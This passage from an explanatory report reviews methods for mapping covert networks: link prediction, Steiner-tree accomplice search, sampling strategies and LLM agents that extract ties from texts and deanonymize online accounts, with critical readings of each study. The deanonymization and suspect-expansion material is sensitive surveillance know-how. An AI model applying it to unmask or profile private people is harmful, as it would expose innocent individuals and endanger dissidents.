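where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two people's degrees and m is the number of ties in the layer. In a layer of 100 ties, people with degrees of 6 and 5 would have a 15% chance of a tie. The method then uses the other layers. If the same pair has a 30% chance of a family tie, the chance of at least one tie of either kind is 40.5%. Once the current estimate treats the two as connected somehow, the probability of a call between them rises from 15% to 37%, which is 0.15 divided by 0.405. Adding up each person's probabilities gives new degrees, and the calculation repeats until the numbers settle.

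Yu and colleagues tested this on the two Sicilian layers and on a Canadian police assessment of drug trafficking by 129 groups. The Canadian data had up to four layers, the largest of which recorded 1,808 joint-offending ties among 1,645 people. Yu and colleagues hid between 10% and 90% of the people and all their ties, and repeated each test 50 times. On a measure that accounts for true and false positives and negatives, the method always beat both random guessing and a version that treated each layer separately. On a second measure, which combines the share of real ties found with the share of non-ties correctly left out, it beat random guessing only when much of the network was visible, whereas a surveiller with one capture sees little of it.

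Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Only 0.13% of the possible ties in the joint-offending layer exist, so even if a method were fifty times more precise than chance, more than nine in ten of the ties it predicted would be wrong. Adding a third layer to the first two reduced the advantage of combining layers, because knowing that two people have some connection then reveals less about which kind it is.

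The algorithm also needs the number of people in the complete network, which is one of the things an investigator would most like to find out. It adds missing people as numbered placeholders with probable ties. If it finds that "person 41" probably knows six suspects, the police might learn that they have overlooked somebody, but not whom to look for.

### Finding the records with someone missing

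In *Node discovery problem for a social network*, Maeno (2007) studies a narrower problem. Suppose a surveiller has many records of joint activity, such as lists of who joined each conference call, and a hidden person joined some of the calls but appears on none of the lists. The node discovery problem is to identify which lists should include that person.

Maeno's example is Mustafa al-Hawsawi, the alleged financial manager who supplied the 9/11 hijackers with more than $300,000. Investigators had not recognised his role when the attack happened. The hope is that the behaviour of the people they knew about would have shown that someone else was involved.

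One of Maeno's two methods sorts people into clusters by how often they appear in the same records, then flags records that mix people from several clusters. If the forger's photographer and his courier have no other contact but keep turning up on the same evenings, someone else may be bringing them together.

The other method estimates how activity normally spreads. It assumes that one person starts each activity and that each of the others joins with a probability that depends on who started it. A computer finds the probabilities that best fit all the records, then calculates how likely each record would be if nobody were missing. It ranks the least likely records as the most suspicious.

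Maeno (2008), in *Node discovery in a networked organization*, tested the statistical method on a map of 107 people in the global jihadist movement. The map came from published research, but the records were simulated. In each one, a person started an activity and all of that person's contacts joined. Maeno then deleted Osama bin Laden, who had eight contacts, from every record. Precision and recall were both 0.78, which corresponds to finding seven of the nine records he belonged in. The two the method missed each involved him and one person who had no other contacts. The top-ranked record contained all eight of his contacts.

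The test conditions favored the method. Only one person was missing, contacts always responded, and the observer saw every possible pattern of activity. In further simulations, the method stayed near its theoretical best when more than 80% of the patterns were visible and did no better than chance when only half were. Maeno calls this a major restriction, and an investigator with one phone would see far fewer than half of the patterns.

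Even a perfect result would only be a list of suspicious records. Somebody would still have to question the people in those records, or read what they wrote, to find out who was missing.

### Starting from one suspect

Missing accomplices can be easier to identify if they already have police files, because the surveiller's task is then to choose the right files from a large database. *The Steiner tree Prosecutor* (Troncoso and Weber, 2024) presents a model for this that needs only one suspect.

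In mathematics, a Steiner tree is the cheapest set of connections that links certain points, using extra points along the way if they help. Troncoso and Weber treat the suspect as someone planning a crime who wants accomplices who are both capable and trusted. Their model needs three inputs:

- a network of people on file, including the suspect
- a "criminal propensity" for each person, based on past offences
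- a social distance for each tie, from 0 for the closest to 1 for the most distant.

The model looks for a tree that starts at the suspect and has the highest value of

Σpᵢ / (P − p₀) − Σdᵢⱼ / D.

The first sum adds the propensities of the people in the tree, and the second adds the distances along the ties that connect them. P and D are the total propensity and distance in the maximum-cost tree that includes everyone, and p₀ is the suspect's own propensity. The analyst also limits the tree's total propensity to a chosen share of P. A higher limit generally produces a longer list of names.

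An example in the article sets P = 7, D = 4.75 and p₀ = 0.5. Adding someone with a propensity of 0.1 across a distance of 0.5 then lowers the total by about 0.09. But if that person leads to two others, each with a propensity of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, each of them adds about 0.12, and including all three raises the total by about 0.14. The model can therefore include someone with almost no criminal history, who might be a go-between or a cousin, simply because that person connects the suspect to people who have one.

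For their main test, Troncoso and Weber used a network from Chile's Public Prosecutor's Office, with 77 suspects and 374 ties drawn from 1,666 offences between 2002 and 2017. In 2018, investigators had identified 12 of the suspects as a gang that burgled unoccupied buildings. Troncoso and Weber ran the model from each gang member with five different limits, for a total of 60 runs.

In the one run that Troncoso and Weber work through in full, the model selected nine people, five of whom belonged to the gang, for a precision of 56%. They give recall as 42%, or five of the gang's 12 members, but one of the 12 was the starting suspect. The model therefore found five of the 11 members it could have found, or 45%. Nine people selected at random from the other 76 suspects would have included about 1.3 gang members on average.

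Troncoso and Weber compared their model's average results with those of two older methods that start from two known members. Their model did better than the method that looks for the strongest chain of ties between the pair. It scored slightly below the other, which also uses propensities, but the differences were not statistically significant at any of the five limits. This does not show that the two methods perform equally well. Matching the older method with one fewer known member would still be useful, because many investigations have only one suspect.

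The comparison omits the simplest alternative, listing the suspect's direct contacts. People in this network have 9.7 contacts on average, so that list would often be about as long as the model's list of nine names. An analyst could also rank the contacts by their number of recent burglaries. Without those comparisons, it is unclear how much the tree adds.

Prosecutors have also used the model in a live case. Chilean police had identified four suspects in a series of violent car robberies by a gang called the "Influencers". Analysts ran the model separately for each suspect, and the four resulting trees led to eight new suspects. Victims then identified all 12 from photographs, and the 12 appeared at a detention hearing. News reports in May 2023 credited the model with a crucial role in the arrest of ten people aged 15 to 22.

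This shows that a prosecutor's office found the output useful enough to act on. It is weaker evidence that the output was correct, because the model's output influenced whose photographs the victims saw, and the article was published without a trial result.

### How much comes from the police database

Both the ties and the propensities in the Chilean test came from the same offence database. The records ended before investigators identified the gang, so they did not state who its members were. But years of police work had already narrowed Chile's population of millions to 77 connected suspects, of whom 12 were in the gang. Even a very good model could not have found a burglar with no record, because that person would not have been among the 77.

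Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves (2018), in *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police*, describe a much larger database of this kind, with 23,666 people and 35,913 ties. Two people have a tie if a federal officer reported that they took part in the same matter under investigation. The officers' methods are classified, and the database includes suspects whom no court has convicted. A model trained on these ties would learn to reproduce officers' judgements about who works with whom, including their mistakes, and a test against the same ties would count those mistakes as correct.

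The way police record ties can also make link prediction look better than it is. A report that names five people as partners creates ten ties. If a test hides one of them, the two people it linked still have three contacts in common, so the common-neighbours score easily recovers it. Success in such a test mostly reflects the fact that the five names were in the same report.

The two Sicilian networks that Ficara and colleagues used show how much the type of record matters. Both came from the same investigation and had about a hundred people. In the meetings network, an average of 66% of the pairs among a person's contacts were also tied to each other, compared with 11% in the phone network. A meeting of six people links all of them to each other, while a phone call links only two people. Counting common neighbours would therefore provide far more evidence for inferring ties in the meetings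 network, even though the clans were the same.

A database also contains many people who only came up in an investigation. Ficara and colleagues describe Project Caviar, a Canadian case against drug importers in which surveillance produced 318 names. Of those, 208 had no part in the trafficking. Analysts removed them before building the network that researchers now use, but someone conducting surveillance mid-case would not have had the filtered list.

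This limits what the Chilean result implies for other covert groups. Members of a banned reading circle may have no criminal records, so a model like this would have neither propensities nor ties to use. A state could supply both by keeping files on political meetings, church attendance or old petitions. The formula would stay the same, and most of the cost would come from building the files.

### Why the gaps are not random

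Ficara and colleagues deleted ties at random, as many tests of link prediction do, but the gaps in real records follow a pattern. Investigators watch the people they already suspect, which Januar and colleagues call a "spotlight" effect. Someone who hides one relationship successfully is likely to hide others. A drug courier is easier to observe than the supplier. The people who assess the evidence also add their own bias. Experiments with police officers have found that an early belief about a suspect's guilt affects how they later judge ambiguous evidence.

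Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Data may be missing completely at random, as when a clerk loses a few pages. They may be missing for reasons that can be explained by the observed data. Or the chance that they are missing may depend on the missing values themselves, as when the records are more likely to omit a pair's relationship if the two people do have a tie. Standard software for network models can handle the first two kinds but not the third, which is the most realistic for a covert group.

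A capture would fall into the manageable middle case if every examined person's records listed all their ties and police followed only those ties. Which ties were missing would then depend only on the observed data. But members of covert groups take care not to leave complete records.

Januar and colleagues measured the consequences in six networks. Four were behind bombings by Jemaah Islamiyah in Indonesia, one was the Hamburg cell connected to 9/11, and one consisted of London gangs. They treated each published network as the truth and hid 10%, 35% or 60% of the entries recording whether two people had a tie. They chose the entries in four ways:

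- independently at random
- according to people's positions in an invented "space", so that more distant pairs were more likely to be missing
- in clumps, so that one missing entry made others nearby more likely
- in clumps that also depended on the real ties and on how many ties each person had.

The researchers made 50 versions for each combination and analysed each version twice, once with the gaps marked as unknown and once with zeros in them. This gave 7,200 damaged networks. For each one, they tried to re-estimate the tendencies that had shaped the original, such as how strongly people with a shared contact tend to know each other.

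When gaps came in clumps, the estimates generally understated this clustering, even with only 10% of entries missing. Filling the gaps with zeros pulled estimates towards zero and made them look more certain than they were. Marking gaps as unknown represented the missing data more accurately, but the estimates varied more, and the software often failed to produce any. The network behind the 2004 bombing of the Australian embassy in Jakarta caused so many problems that Januar and colleagues left it out of the comparison of errors.

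A closer test used the 2005 Bali bombing network with 35% of its entries hidden. When real ties were no more likely to be missing than non-ties, the clustering estimates centred on the right value. The estimates were too low when real ties were more likely to be missing, and too high when they were less likely. At the strongest settings, the odds of being missing differed by a factor of about 2.7 between ties and non-ties. An investigator would not know which of these cases applied to her own data.

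Hiding the ties of well-connected people had a more abrupt effect. The network stopped looking centralised as soon as those ties became slightly more likely than others to be missing. A surveiller could wrongly conclude that a group had no leader because the leader was good at staying out of the records.

These distortions also affect the common-neighbours score. In the five-person example, losing the tie between Anna and Clara would halve Anna and Boris's score. Someone who hides most of their ties has few recorded contacts to share with anyone, so the people best at hiding score lowest. In the Oversize case, most of the 17 predicted ties joined people in the core of the network, whom the police had already watched closely. Tests that delete ties at random will overstate how well the method finds ties to people who were watched less closely.

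### What AI could add

Faster arithmetic will not make much difference to the methods in this section, because their calculations took little computing time long before AI agents. A computer can count shared contacts for 182 people in a fraction of a second. The slowest method here, Maeno's, needed several hours on an ordinary computer in 2008 for a network of nearly a thousand people.

A graph neural network, a machine-learning model that learns from examples which patterns of ties go together, might predict missing ties better than a fixed formula such as common neighbours. In 2021 Ficara and colleagues considered it practically impossible to train neural networks for their kind of analysis because there were too few reliable and complete criminal datasets. Yu and colleagues proposed graph neural networks as future work and had not compared them with their own method. Larger police databases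 would ease the shortage of examples, but a model trained on them would also learn where police had chosen to look.

Language models could help in a different way, by using what people wrote or said. The strongest evidence for any of the 17 Oversize predictions came from a tapped call in which one dealer in the predicted pair told a third member about the other's arrest. A formula that uses only who called whom could not have found this evidence. Berlusconi and colleagues had to search the court documents themselves for about 33 pairs across the different scores. An agent that could do this reliably might check all 100 pairs with at least two shared contacts.

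The risk is that a reader who searches the files hard enough will find some reason to link almost any two drug dealers in the same province, and an agent could produce such reasons much faster than a person. An agent could also check a few hundred randomly chosen pairs, without knowing which ones the formula had picked, to measure how often the files seem to support a tie that nobody had predicted.

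## Choosing whom to examine next

Suppose the investigator can examine up to ten people by obtaining their call records and questioning them. From each examination she learns whether that person is a forger and whom they know, and she also collects statements about other people, some of them false. She then picks the next person, who may be one of the original forty contacts or someone whose name she has just learned.

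*Selective Harvesting over Networks* (Murai, Rennó and colleagues, 2017) studies searches where the searcher can examine only people tied to someone already examined, so each choice affects who is available later.

### The RedLearn experiment

Wijegunawardana, Ojha and colleagues simulated this kind of search with members who lie about each other in *Sampling a Network to Find Nodes of Interest* (2017). The searcher starts with one known "person of interest", or target, and a fixed number of "monitors". Placing a monitor on someone reveals whether they are a target, who their contacts are, and whether they say each contact is a target. The first two findings are always correct, but what the person says about their contacts can be false.

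The study compared four simple rules for placing the next monitor:

- choose at random
- choose the person whom the most examined people have called a target
- do the same, but count only statements by confirmed targets
- choose the person with the most confirmed targets among their contacts, and ignore what anyone says.

RedLearn, the study's own method, estimates each unexamined person's probability of being a target using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The measurements include how many of the person's examined contacts are targets and what each kind of contact said. RedLearn also estimates how reliable statements are. For example, if confirmed targets have called ten people innocent and six of them turned out to be targets, it gives the next person they call innocent a 60% chance of being a target. It learns only from people already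 examined, so it has almost no data at the start.

Wijegunawardana and colleagues had no data on how terrorists lie, so they invented a model. Each person has an honesty score h, which averages 0.5, and a rank. A target lies about another target with probability

(1 − h) × (rank of the person described) / (rank of the speaker),

up to a maximum of 1. A courier of rank 2 with average honesty always lies about a commander of rank 4, while a commander with the same honesty lies about the courier a quarter of the time. Targets also falsely accuse innocent people, with probability 1 − h. Without false accusations, a single accusation would be proof.

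Under this model, a courier's denial that someone is involved can be evidence that the person is guilty. The courier always calls the commander innocent but calls an innocent contact innocent only half the time, so his denial doubles the odds that the person is the commander rather than an innocent contact.

The study tested two assumptions about non-targets. Under the first, they know who the targets are and lie in the same way. Under the second, they know nothing and call everyone innocent.

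### When a simple rule is enough

The experiment used two real networks. One consisted of 139 terrorists and the 1,042 ties between them, from the Indonesian network led by Noordin Top. The targets were those who used a particular means of communication, between 5 and 18 people depending on the version. The other was a sample of 26,220 users of a Slovak social network, where the targets were users aged 28 to 32 or those under 160 cm tall. The experiment therefore did not test whether a method can pick out terrorists among civilians.

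Wijegunawardana and colleagues ran each strategy 25 times for each network and lying model. They then repeated the runs with all ties between targets deleted, to represent targets who hide their contact with each other. The table gives the percentage of targets found after examining 10% of the network, for the Noordin Top version with 18 targets and for the age group in the social network.

| Network | Ties between targets | Non-targets know the targets | Random | Most accusations | Most accusations by targets | Most target contacts | RedLearn |
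|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noordin Top | kept | yes | 28 | 54 | 66 | 70 | 60 |
| Noordin Top | kept | no | 28 | 68 | 67 | 74 | 62 |
| Noordin Top | deleted | yes | 12 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 30 |
| Noordin Top | deleted | no | 15 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 35 |
| Social network | kept | yes | 7 | 5 | 20 | 22 | 14 |
| Social network | kept | no | 7 | 20 | 19 | 22 | 12 |
| Social network | deleted | yes | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
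| Social network | deleted | no | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |

When targets' ties to each other are visible, examining whoever has the most target contacts works best. RedLearn beat this rule in one of 42 comparisons across all the networks, budgets and lying models. When the ties were deleted, RedLearn beat every other strategy in 38 of 42.

The study's headline claim is that RedLearn improves on the next best strategy by "up to 340%". This figure appears to come from the fourth row, where RedLearn found 35% of targets and the best of the three suspicion-based rules found 8%. But random choice found 15%, which makes it the next best strategy, and RedLearn's improvement over it was about 130%. The percentages also seem to include the target known at the start, who is one of 18 (5.6%). Without that person, RedLearn found about 5.3 new targets, random choice 1.7, and the best suspicion-based rule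 fewer than one.

The deleted ties also give RedLearn an artificial clue. If no target has a visible tie to another, anyone with a confirmed target among their contacts must be innocent. Choosing the person with the most target contacts therefore selects non-targets, which explains why that rule does worse than chance. *Sampling dark networks to locate people of interest* (Wijegunawardana, Ojha and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the study, attributes RedLearn's success mainly to learning that targets have few target contacts. A surveiller who guessed this could write it as a one-line rule, but neither version of the study tests such a rule.

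A fairer test in the 2018 version hides only half of the ties between targets. RedLearn lost less performance than the simple rules as more ties were hidden. When Wijegunawardana and colleagues embedded artificial groups of 111 people in a college Facebook network, RedLearn did best against groups with a strict chain of command, where each member knows few others, while counting target contacts worked well against tight clusters.

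The 2018 study also drops the assumption that an examination always reveals whether someone is a target. Targets pass as innocent about half the time in this version, so a second method, RedLearnRS, sometimes examines people again after clearing them. It re-examined innocent people 1.61 times on average and targets 1.68 times. Wijegunawardana and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method does not monitor innocent people excessively, but the similar averages also mean that being innocent gave people little protection from repeated examination.

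The burden on innocent people was much greater in the large social network. Even the best result in the table required examining 22% of the age group, about 2,600 people, to find about 380 targets, so six out of seven people examined were not targets.

### Tunnel vision

A method that learns from the people it has already examined can keep choosing similar people. If the first two forgers the investigator finds are both printers, she may keep examining printers and never reach the couriers. Murai and colleagues call this the "tunnel vision effect". They tested nine methods on seven networks, none of them covert, and found that the best method on one network could be the worst on another.

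Their remedy was to switch between several methods during a search, so that each could learn from people the others had chosen. In one network of scientific papers, training a method on examples gathered this way increased the targets it found in 700 examinations from about 403 to 427. A more elaborate scheme, which favoured whichever methods were doing well, beat the best single method on five networks, though by more than 3% on only one. The main advantage is that a surveiller need not know beforehand which method suits the network.

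Searching more widely burdens the people searched. Wijegunawardana and colleagues object to methods that deliberately explore the network, because the surveiller would have to investigate people who are not suspects. Switching between methods partly avoids this, because everyone examined is at least one method's leading suspect.

### Reading a discovery curve

A discovery curve plots the number of members found against the number of people examined. The invented figures below show how many of the twenty forgers the investigator finds as she examines more people, now with a larger budget.

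| People examined | Forgers found | New forgers in the last five examinations | Examinations per new forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 10 | 0 | none found |

The slope of the curve is the number of new forgers found per examination, so one divided by the slope is the number of examinations likely needed to find the next forger. After twenty examinations, the investigator has averaged two per forger, but finding the latest forger took five. The latest figure matters more than the average when she is deciding whether to continue.

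An agent could reduce the time needed to find forgers by choosing people better, which makes the curve steeper, or by making each examination quicker, which leaves the curve as it is. Suppose an examination takes eight hours, and the investigator stops when finding another forger would take more than twenty hours. She stops after fifteen people, because finding the next forger would take forty hours. If an agent halves the time per examination, finding that forger takes twenty hours, so she continues to twenty people. Her total time falls from 120 hours to 80, and she finds one more forger, but she also examines four more innocent people.

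The number of examinations needed to find each target can rise steeply as a search goes on. In the fourth row of the earlier table, RedLearn needed just over two examinations per target among the first 14 people it examined, about five among the next 21, and about 28 among the 35 after that. By then it had examined half the network and found two thirds of the targets.

A curve can flatten before the surveiller has found everyone. In another version of the Noordin Top network, one of the eleven targets had no ties, and no strategy found more than 91% of the targets. The forgers' curve could also flatten because the surveiller has exhausted one cluster and has no tie leading to the next.

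### How AI agents search

None of the experiments below compares an AI agent with RedLearn's simple rules, but several test parts of the same task. An agent's most obvious advantage is that it can read, so it could compare a person's whole statement with other records, whereas RedLearn reduces everything an examined person says to a yes or no about each contact.

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Kierston & KierstonBench*, tested sixteen language models as investigators in a simulated city of about 125,000 people. The models could search phone, bank, vehicle and government records, and had twenty minutes and one attempt at each task. In one task, a caller falsely reported an armed man breaking into a house. Fifteen models correctly named the caller as the person responsible, and the other gave no answer.

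That lie was unusually easy to check because the records showed that the caller's phone was nowhere near the house. The records may not contradict a courier who claims not to know what his cousin does for a living. Agents can also miss evidence in material they have already found. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, tested eight agents on 750 tasks and found that the agents reached the relevant pages but rarely extracted the decisive evidence.

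The models did much worse when they had to find an unknown culprit. In five of Semenov and Dorofeev's tasks, they were given records from the minutes around a shooting, bombing or abduction and asked to name the perpetrator. None of the 80 attempts succeeded; 53 ended in a wrong answer, 26 in an abstention and one in no answer. The models were allowed to abstain, and some cases may have been impossible to solve from the records.

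The agents' search logs show a form of tunnel vision. In a school shooting case, an early estimate of phone locations ruled out a phone that could have been at the school. Later searches screened the people who remained and never returned to those excluded. Semenov and Dorofeev found no sign that the agents revised their first hypotheses in these runs, although an agent could in principle do so at any time.

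Two other tasks were closer to mapping a group. The best score for listing the people taking part in a protest was 0.36 out of 1, and nine of the sixteen models abstained. No model scored above zero at working out who had met at a venue.

Agents have done better at following a trail from a single clue. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a security alert from a simulated company, which might name only one email address, and asked them to trace the whole attack through hundreds of thousands of events. Five agent designs, including a team of specialists under a coordinator, found 82–88% of the addresses and domains involved, but their precision was only 61–72%, so about a third of what they reported was wrong. Amouyal and colleagues warn that an early mistake can shape every later query. In a search for people, each wrong identification could waste an examination and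 lead the search to that person's friends.

Running several branches at once might protect against fixing on an early suspect. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a hidden tree of 772 points, each with an unknown value. Models could query only points next to those they had already explored, and some branches looked promising at first but did not lead to the best values. With 48 queries, GPT-5 reached an average of 63% of the highest possible value. A rule that chose randomly but favoured points next to high values reached 96%.

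When the researchers split GPT-5's 48 queries into four runs of twelve and kept the best result, its score rose to 94%. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting cannot help an ideal searcher, which could make all the same queries in a single run. Splitting helped GPT-5 because the model tended to follow a branch to the end once it had chosen one. GPT-5 ran here with minimal reasoning, and much stronger models now exist, so current models may not show this weakness to the same degree.

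Parallel runs are also less useful when examinations are scarce. An agent can read one seized phone under ten different hypotheses at little extra cost. But an investigator who may examine only ten people and chooses them all at once cannot use what the first one says to choose the second.

Hubs are also likely to mislead a search, although these experiments did not test this directly. If all the forgers use the same taxi firm, a search that counts target contacts will pick the firm's number before any real accomplice. An agent that reads the messages might recognise the taxi firm immediately, while one that treats every link to a suspect as suspicious might investigate its drivers. The Noordin Top data would not reveal this mistake, because everyone in that network was a terrorist. In the version with 18 targets, all the targets also had more ties than average, so the results would have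 overstated how well it works to follow well-connected people.

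## Reading records and identifying people with AI agents

A message in the arrested man's phone might read "Uncle says M. is bringing the photos on Friday". To add this to a graph, an investigator has to notice that it mentions two people and a delivery, then decide whether "M." is the contact saved as "Mirek football" and whether "Uncle" is the "Uncle" from another chat or a real uncle. Then they have to find out who Mirek is. The phone company may have a name and address for his number. If it doesn't, or if the chat shows only a username, they have to work from what Mirek has written about himself.

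Researchers have tested language models on each part of this work, though rarely on seized records. The best measurements are of how well models match an anonymous account to a named person.

### Turning text into people and ties

Boudourides (2026), in *LLMs for qualitative and mixed-methods social network analysis*, argues that language models are good at finding the names in a text, but that their ability to judge how those people are connected varies between models and depends on how explicit the text is. The message about the photos shows that somebody expects M. on Friday, but not whether M. is a forger or a courier who does not know what is in the envelope.

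Even identifying the people is hard, because a text may refer to one person in several ways. Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera (2025), in *CORE-KG*, built graphs from 20 American court cases about human smuggling. In one case, a standard program that uses a language model recorded the main figure as two people, one under a surname and one under a fuller name. Their system, CORE-KG, combined the two.

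Treating one person as two hides shared contacts. In the earlier example of five people, Anna and Boris shared two contacts, Clara and David. If Anna's messages mention "Clara" and Boris's mention "the printer's wife", a program that fails to connect the two descriptions will find only David as a shared contact. Merging two different people called "Uncle" makes strangers appear to share a contact, and may create a hub who does not exist.

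*LINK-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) describes a later system by the same researchers for longer documents. A language model reads a document in short pieces and keeps a running table that matches descriptions to names. It then replaces the descriptions with names and extracts people and relationships from the edited text. The table also stores details that distinguish people who share a description, because "the driver" might be a defendant in one paragraph and a border patrol agent in the next. If the text mentions "the passengers" without naming them all, the system leaves the phrase unmatched.

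Duplicates made up 36.0% of the entries in the standard program's graphs of nine long court cases, compared with 26.1% in CORE-KG's and 17.8% in LINK-KG's. The entries included vehicles, places and routes as well as people. LINK-KG ran on a freely downloadable model and a single graphics processor, so an investigator could use a system like this without sending evidence to an AI company.

Meher and colleagues had no correct graphs to compare these with, so they could not calculate recall or precision. Their measure, which an expert checked by hand, counts duplicate entries for the same person that the system failed to merge. It does not penalise merging two different smugglers or leaving somebody out. In one long case the standard program produced 149 entries, LINK-KG 64 and CORE-KG 37. Some of the entries missing from the two smaller graphs were duplicates or irrelevant court terms, but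 some may have been real people.

Court opinions are also easier to read than the messages on a seized phone. A judge has already worked out who did what and written it down for strangers, whereas friends in a chat leave out what they both know.

Models can also read less orderly material. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), researchers gave a model one man's emails, and it listed his key relationships, including one that involved flirtatious messages and secret meetings. They also had a model search personal photographs for signs of relationships. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using GPT-4-turbo to turn chat logs into a graph of names, addresses and phone numbers. For *A City of Millions* (2025), researchers used a model to extract characters and their relationships from about 70,000 books.

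The amount of text is therefore not much of an obstacle, but accuracy may be. According to *SymbolicThought* (2025), a paper on extracting human relationships from text, language models invent facts, contradict themselves and often fail to predict key relationships precisely. Demonstrations on emails and chats are weak evidence about recall or precision, because a list of relationships can look convincing and still be incomplete or wrong.

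### Matching anonymous accounts to named people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often language models can identify the person behind an online account. They needed accounts that looked anonymous but whose owners they knew, so they chose users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They used a model to remove names, links and usernames from these users' profiles, but kept details such as employers, places and interests. They also split individual Reddit users' posts between two artificial accounts and tested whether a system could match the two.

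In the first experiment, an AI agent received cleaned summaries of 338 Hacker News users and searched the web to identify them. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for. Of the 251 names it gave, 90% were correct.

The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile. Dividing the cost of all 338 profiles by the 226 successes gives about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. This doesn't include the time needed to check the 251 names and find the 25 wrong ones.

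Identifying people costs more when they reveal less about themselves. Among 36 Reddit users who had discussed careers in software, the agent correctly identified nine and got one wrong. At the same price per profile, each correct identification cost $4 to $16. Among 25 Reddit users who posted about academic life, it correctly identified 13 and got five wrong.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent searched for 33 of the scientists and named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. This test is closer to a real case because Anthropic had tried to conceal the scientists' identities. But the researchers had no list of the right answers, so they judged each match by comparing the interview with the scientist's public record.

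An agent that searches the web makes it hard to separate the language model's contribution from the search engine's. The researchers therefore built a second system, which follows four fixed stages instead of deciding for itself what to do:

- **Extract.** A model summarises what each person's posts reveal, such as their job, city and hobbies.
- **Search.** Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates whose numbers are closest.
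- **Reason.** A model compares the leading candidates in detail and chooses one or none.
- **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match, and the researchers discard matches below a cut-off. A higher cut-off generally raises precision and lowers recall.

They tested this system on 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for each owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table gives recall at three levels of precision.

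| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older formula that compares listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search and reason | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the reasoning stage raised recall from 4.4% to 45.1%, but a few confident mistakes at the search stage explain much of this tenfold gain. A recall of 4.4% means 43 correct matches, and a list that short can reach 99% precision only if it has no errors. At 98% precision, search without reasoning found 159 correct matches with at most three errors. In a separate analysis of pool size, recall with reasoning at 99% precision was 33.0%, rather than 45.1%, with the same number of candidates.

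The doubling of recall at 90% precision is a more reliable result. But high precision still matters a lot to an investigator, and reasoning clearly helps at high precision too.

In the Reddit tests, the system matched more users when it had more text. Using only discussions of films, at 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. When it could use everything people had written before and after a one-year gap, with at least 100 comments on each side, it matched 67%. It would have far less text to use for a nickname that appears in six messages about football.

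### Why real aliases are harder

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high because people who link their account to their CV are making little effort to stay anonymous. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still be similar for other accounts, because a well-calibrated system will decline to answer when it has little evidence. This is plausible for people who simply reveal less, but less convincing for members of a covert network, some of whom may deliberately mislead anyone who reads their messages.

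The web searches may also have made the agent's task too easy, because the original Hacker News profiles, with their links to LinkedIn, were public and a search could have found them. The models had also probably seen Hacker News posts during training. The researchers point out that recall improved when a model reasoned for longer, which suggests that memory does not fully explain the results.

A bigger problem for the investigator is that the person she is looking for may not be among her candidates. In most of the tests that used the four-stage system, a correct match always existed. Let π be the share of aliases that have a match among the candidates. The system matches a share T of these correctly and a share W wrongly. It also names somebody for a share F of the aliases that have no match. Then

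precision = πT / [πT + πW + (1 − π)F].

Suppose T is 50%, and W and F are both 5%. If every alias has a match, precision is 91%. If only one in ten does, precision falls to 50%, even though T, W and F haven't changed.

Lermen and colleagues tested this on 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. They calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. That would require a false-match rate (F) of about one in a million, and a test on 5,000 people cannot establish a rate that low. Even if the system made no false matches among them, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%.

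Matching also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and the researchers extrapolate to about 45% with a million. Starting with a short list of suspects makes matching easier but increases the chance that the right person isn't on the list.

The studies contain little evidence about how much human work the agent replaces. Lermen and colleagues write that it does in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but they did not time any investigators. The 0.1% recall in the table is for an older formula, not for a person using a search engine. Lermen and colleagues think language models mainly make identification cheaper, because a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues.

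### What other identification studies measure

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents can link records that contain no names, partly using a new set of tests called InferLink. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built AutoProfiler, a team of four agents that collects personal details from someone's posts. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tried to recognise authors by their writing style.

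| Study | What the system receives | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Summary of an account, plus web search | Naming the owner | 67%, at 90% precision |
| Ko and colleagues | Two altered film ratings and 1,000 people's rating histories | Choosing the right history | 79.2% |
| Du and colleagues | Posts by very famous people, with names masked | Inferring enough for GPT-4 to guess the person | 92% |
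| Zhang and Zhang | News article and a database of authors' earlier work | Ranking the true author first | 7.8% |

These percentages are not comparable, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty.

The film ratings come from a dataset that Netflix published without customers' names. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a formula could match some of these ratings to public reviews. Ko and colleagues gave agents two to eight of a person's ratings, after altering some of the scores and shifting the dates by up to 21 days. The agents had to find that person among 1,000 customers.

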